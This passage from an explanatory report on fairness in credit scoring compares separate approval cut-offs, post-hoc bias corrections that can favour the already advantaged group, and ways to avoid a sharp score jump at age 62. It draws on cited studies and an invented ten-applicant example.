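Lowering the cut-off for one group has the same effect on approvals as raising its scores. Adding 0.94 to every senior applicant's score and keeping the cut-off at 0.5 approves the same people as lowering the cut-off for seniors to −0.44. But lowering the cut-off leaves the scores unchanged, so any interest rates or credit limits based on them also stay the same.

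The best evidence on separate cut-offs in credit concerns neighbourhoods. In the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper *One Threshold Doesn’t Fit All* (2022), Meursault, Moulton and colleagues used a sample of US credit bureau records from 2000 to 2021. They counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account within two years, and left out people already in default. The records cover all of a person's debts, so the researchers assumed that repayment of existing debts shows how the person would have repaid a new loan.

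An area counted as lower-income if its median income was below 80% of the median for the surrounding metropolitan area, or for the state if it was outside a metropolitan area. The study used the single cut-off that maximised a simulated profit, defined as the number of approved applicants who repaid minus four times the number who defaulted. With a boosted-tree model and recent data, this cut-off approved 91% of applicants who repaid in other areas but only 85% in lower-income ones.

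Meursault and colleagues then lowered the cut-off for lower-income areas until both rates were about 91%, and kept the other cut-off unchanged. When they applied the method to later data, it had these effects:

| Share of people in lower-income areas | One cut-off | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 58.6% | 68.2% |
| Defaulters approved | 2.3% | 4.1% |

The lender would approve about five more people who repay for each additional defaulter. Meursault and colleagues estimate the cost at about 0.6% of simulated profit. This estimate does not fit well with the shares in the table, because by their formula, 9.6 more repayers and 1.8 more defaulters per hundred people would raise profit. The cost is therefore uncertain, though it appears to be small.

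They also found that switching from logistic regression with one cut-off to boosted trees with separate cut-offs removed a gap of about 7 points and still raised simulated profit by about half a percent. A lender that plans to replace its model could introduce a correction at the same time, using the gain from the better model to offset the correction's cost.

Meursault and colleagues leave open whether US law allows separate cut-offs by neighbourhood, since where people live is related to race. They suggest that special purpose credit programs might allow them. A lower cut-off for applicants aged 62 and over has a clearer legal basis, because Regulation B lets lenders favour applicants of that age. But the study did not compare age groups, so its estimates of costs and benefits may not apply to these applicants.

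### Helping the wrong group

An adjustment widens the gap between groups if it helps the group that already has an advantage. This happened with two of the six post-hoc methods that McConvey and colleagues tested on their model of student success, using 42,138 held-out records. Their versions of both methods treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students.

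One method changes uncertain predictions, those with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, in favour of the supposedly disadvantaged group. It widened the gap from 16 points to 21. The other method changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and widened the gap to 20 points. Among international students who did not complete their programme, the share wrongly predicted to succeed rose from 56% to 77%. A college that used these predictions to offer help would have missed more of the students who needed it.

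McConvey and colleagues then reran both methods, treating the group with the lower predicted success rate as disadvantaged. The method for uncertain predictions narrowed the gap to 8.6 points. The other method changed nothing because its rules worked only for a minority.

Seniors are usually a small share of loan applicants, so software that assumes the smaller group is disadvantaged would raise their scores whether or not the model underrates them. Choosing the group with the lower approval rate is also unreliable, since a model can underrate a group with high scores. A lender should instead check which group repays more often than its scores predict.

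An adjustment can equalise a measure without improving the predictions. A third method almost closed the gap between men and women in the share of successful students the model identified, by predicting success for nearly everyone. Among students who did not complete, the share wrongly predicted to succeed rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men. A lender could likewise equalise its true positive rates by approving almost every applicant.

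### The 62nd birthday

A correction that starts at a fixed age treats people just below and just above that age very differently. Suppose the invented lender adds 0.94 to the score of every applicant aged 62 or over. An applicant aged 61 with a score of −0.2 is below the cut-off of 0.5 and is refused. At 62, with the same record, they score 0.74 and get the loan, although their risk has hardly changed.

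The lender could phase in the correction, for example by adding a tenth of it each year from age 62 to 72. This removes the jump at 62, but a 63-year-old gets a correction of only 0.09, even if the model underrates them by the full amount. Starting before 62 would avoid this, but US law makes it harder to favour applicants under 62 because of their age.

In *Fair Bubble Sort* (2026), Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo propose a method without age bands. They argue that bands create arbitrary boundaries and treat everyone inside them alike. They measure fairness with the *Kendall correlation* between age and rank. This is the number of pairs in which the younger person ranks higher, minus the number in which the older person does, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of zero means that neither tends to rank higher.

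The method swaps neighbours in the ranking until the correlation is close enough to zero. Each swap changes the order of only one pair. Ferrara and colleagues proved that the method reaches the target with as few changed pairs as possible. Another version first swaps the neighbours whose scores are closest.

Among the ten applicants from the start of the report, the younger person ranks higher in 30 of the 45 pairs, so the correlation is (30 − 15) / 45, or 0.33. This version makes seven swaps, after which the younger person ranks higher in 23 pairs and the older person in 22, as close to equal as an odd number of pairs allows. The order changes from A B C D E F G H I J to C B A F E D G I H J.

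F, the 71-year-old who would repay, now ranks above E, the 45-year-old who would default, which corrects one of the two original mistakes. But D, a 29-year-old who would repay, has dropped below E, so there are still two wrongly ranked pairs and the AUC is still 0.92. If the lender again approves six people, it approves the same six and still turns down G, the 66-year-old who would repay.

The method cannot target cases where creditworthy older applicants are ranked too low, because its measure of fairness does not include repayment. In most credit data, older people have higher scores on average, so the method would move them down the ranking even if they repay more often than their scores predict. US lenders are not allowed to do this to seniors.

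A better way to avoid a jump at 62 is to let the recalibration line change gradually with age. The lender would estimate how the repayment rate at each score varies with age and correct the scores accordingly. A 61-year-old and a 62-year-old with the same record would then get nearly the same score. The lender would still need enough loans to older people to estimate the change, and a US lender could use the result only to raise seniors' scores.
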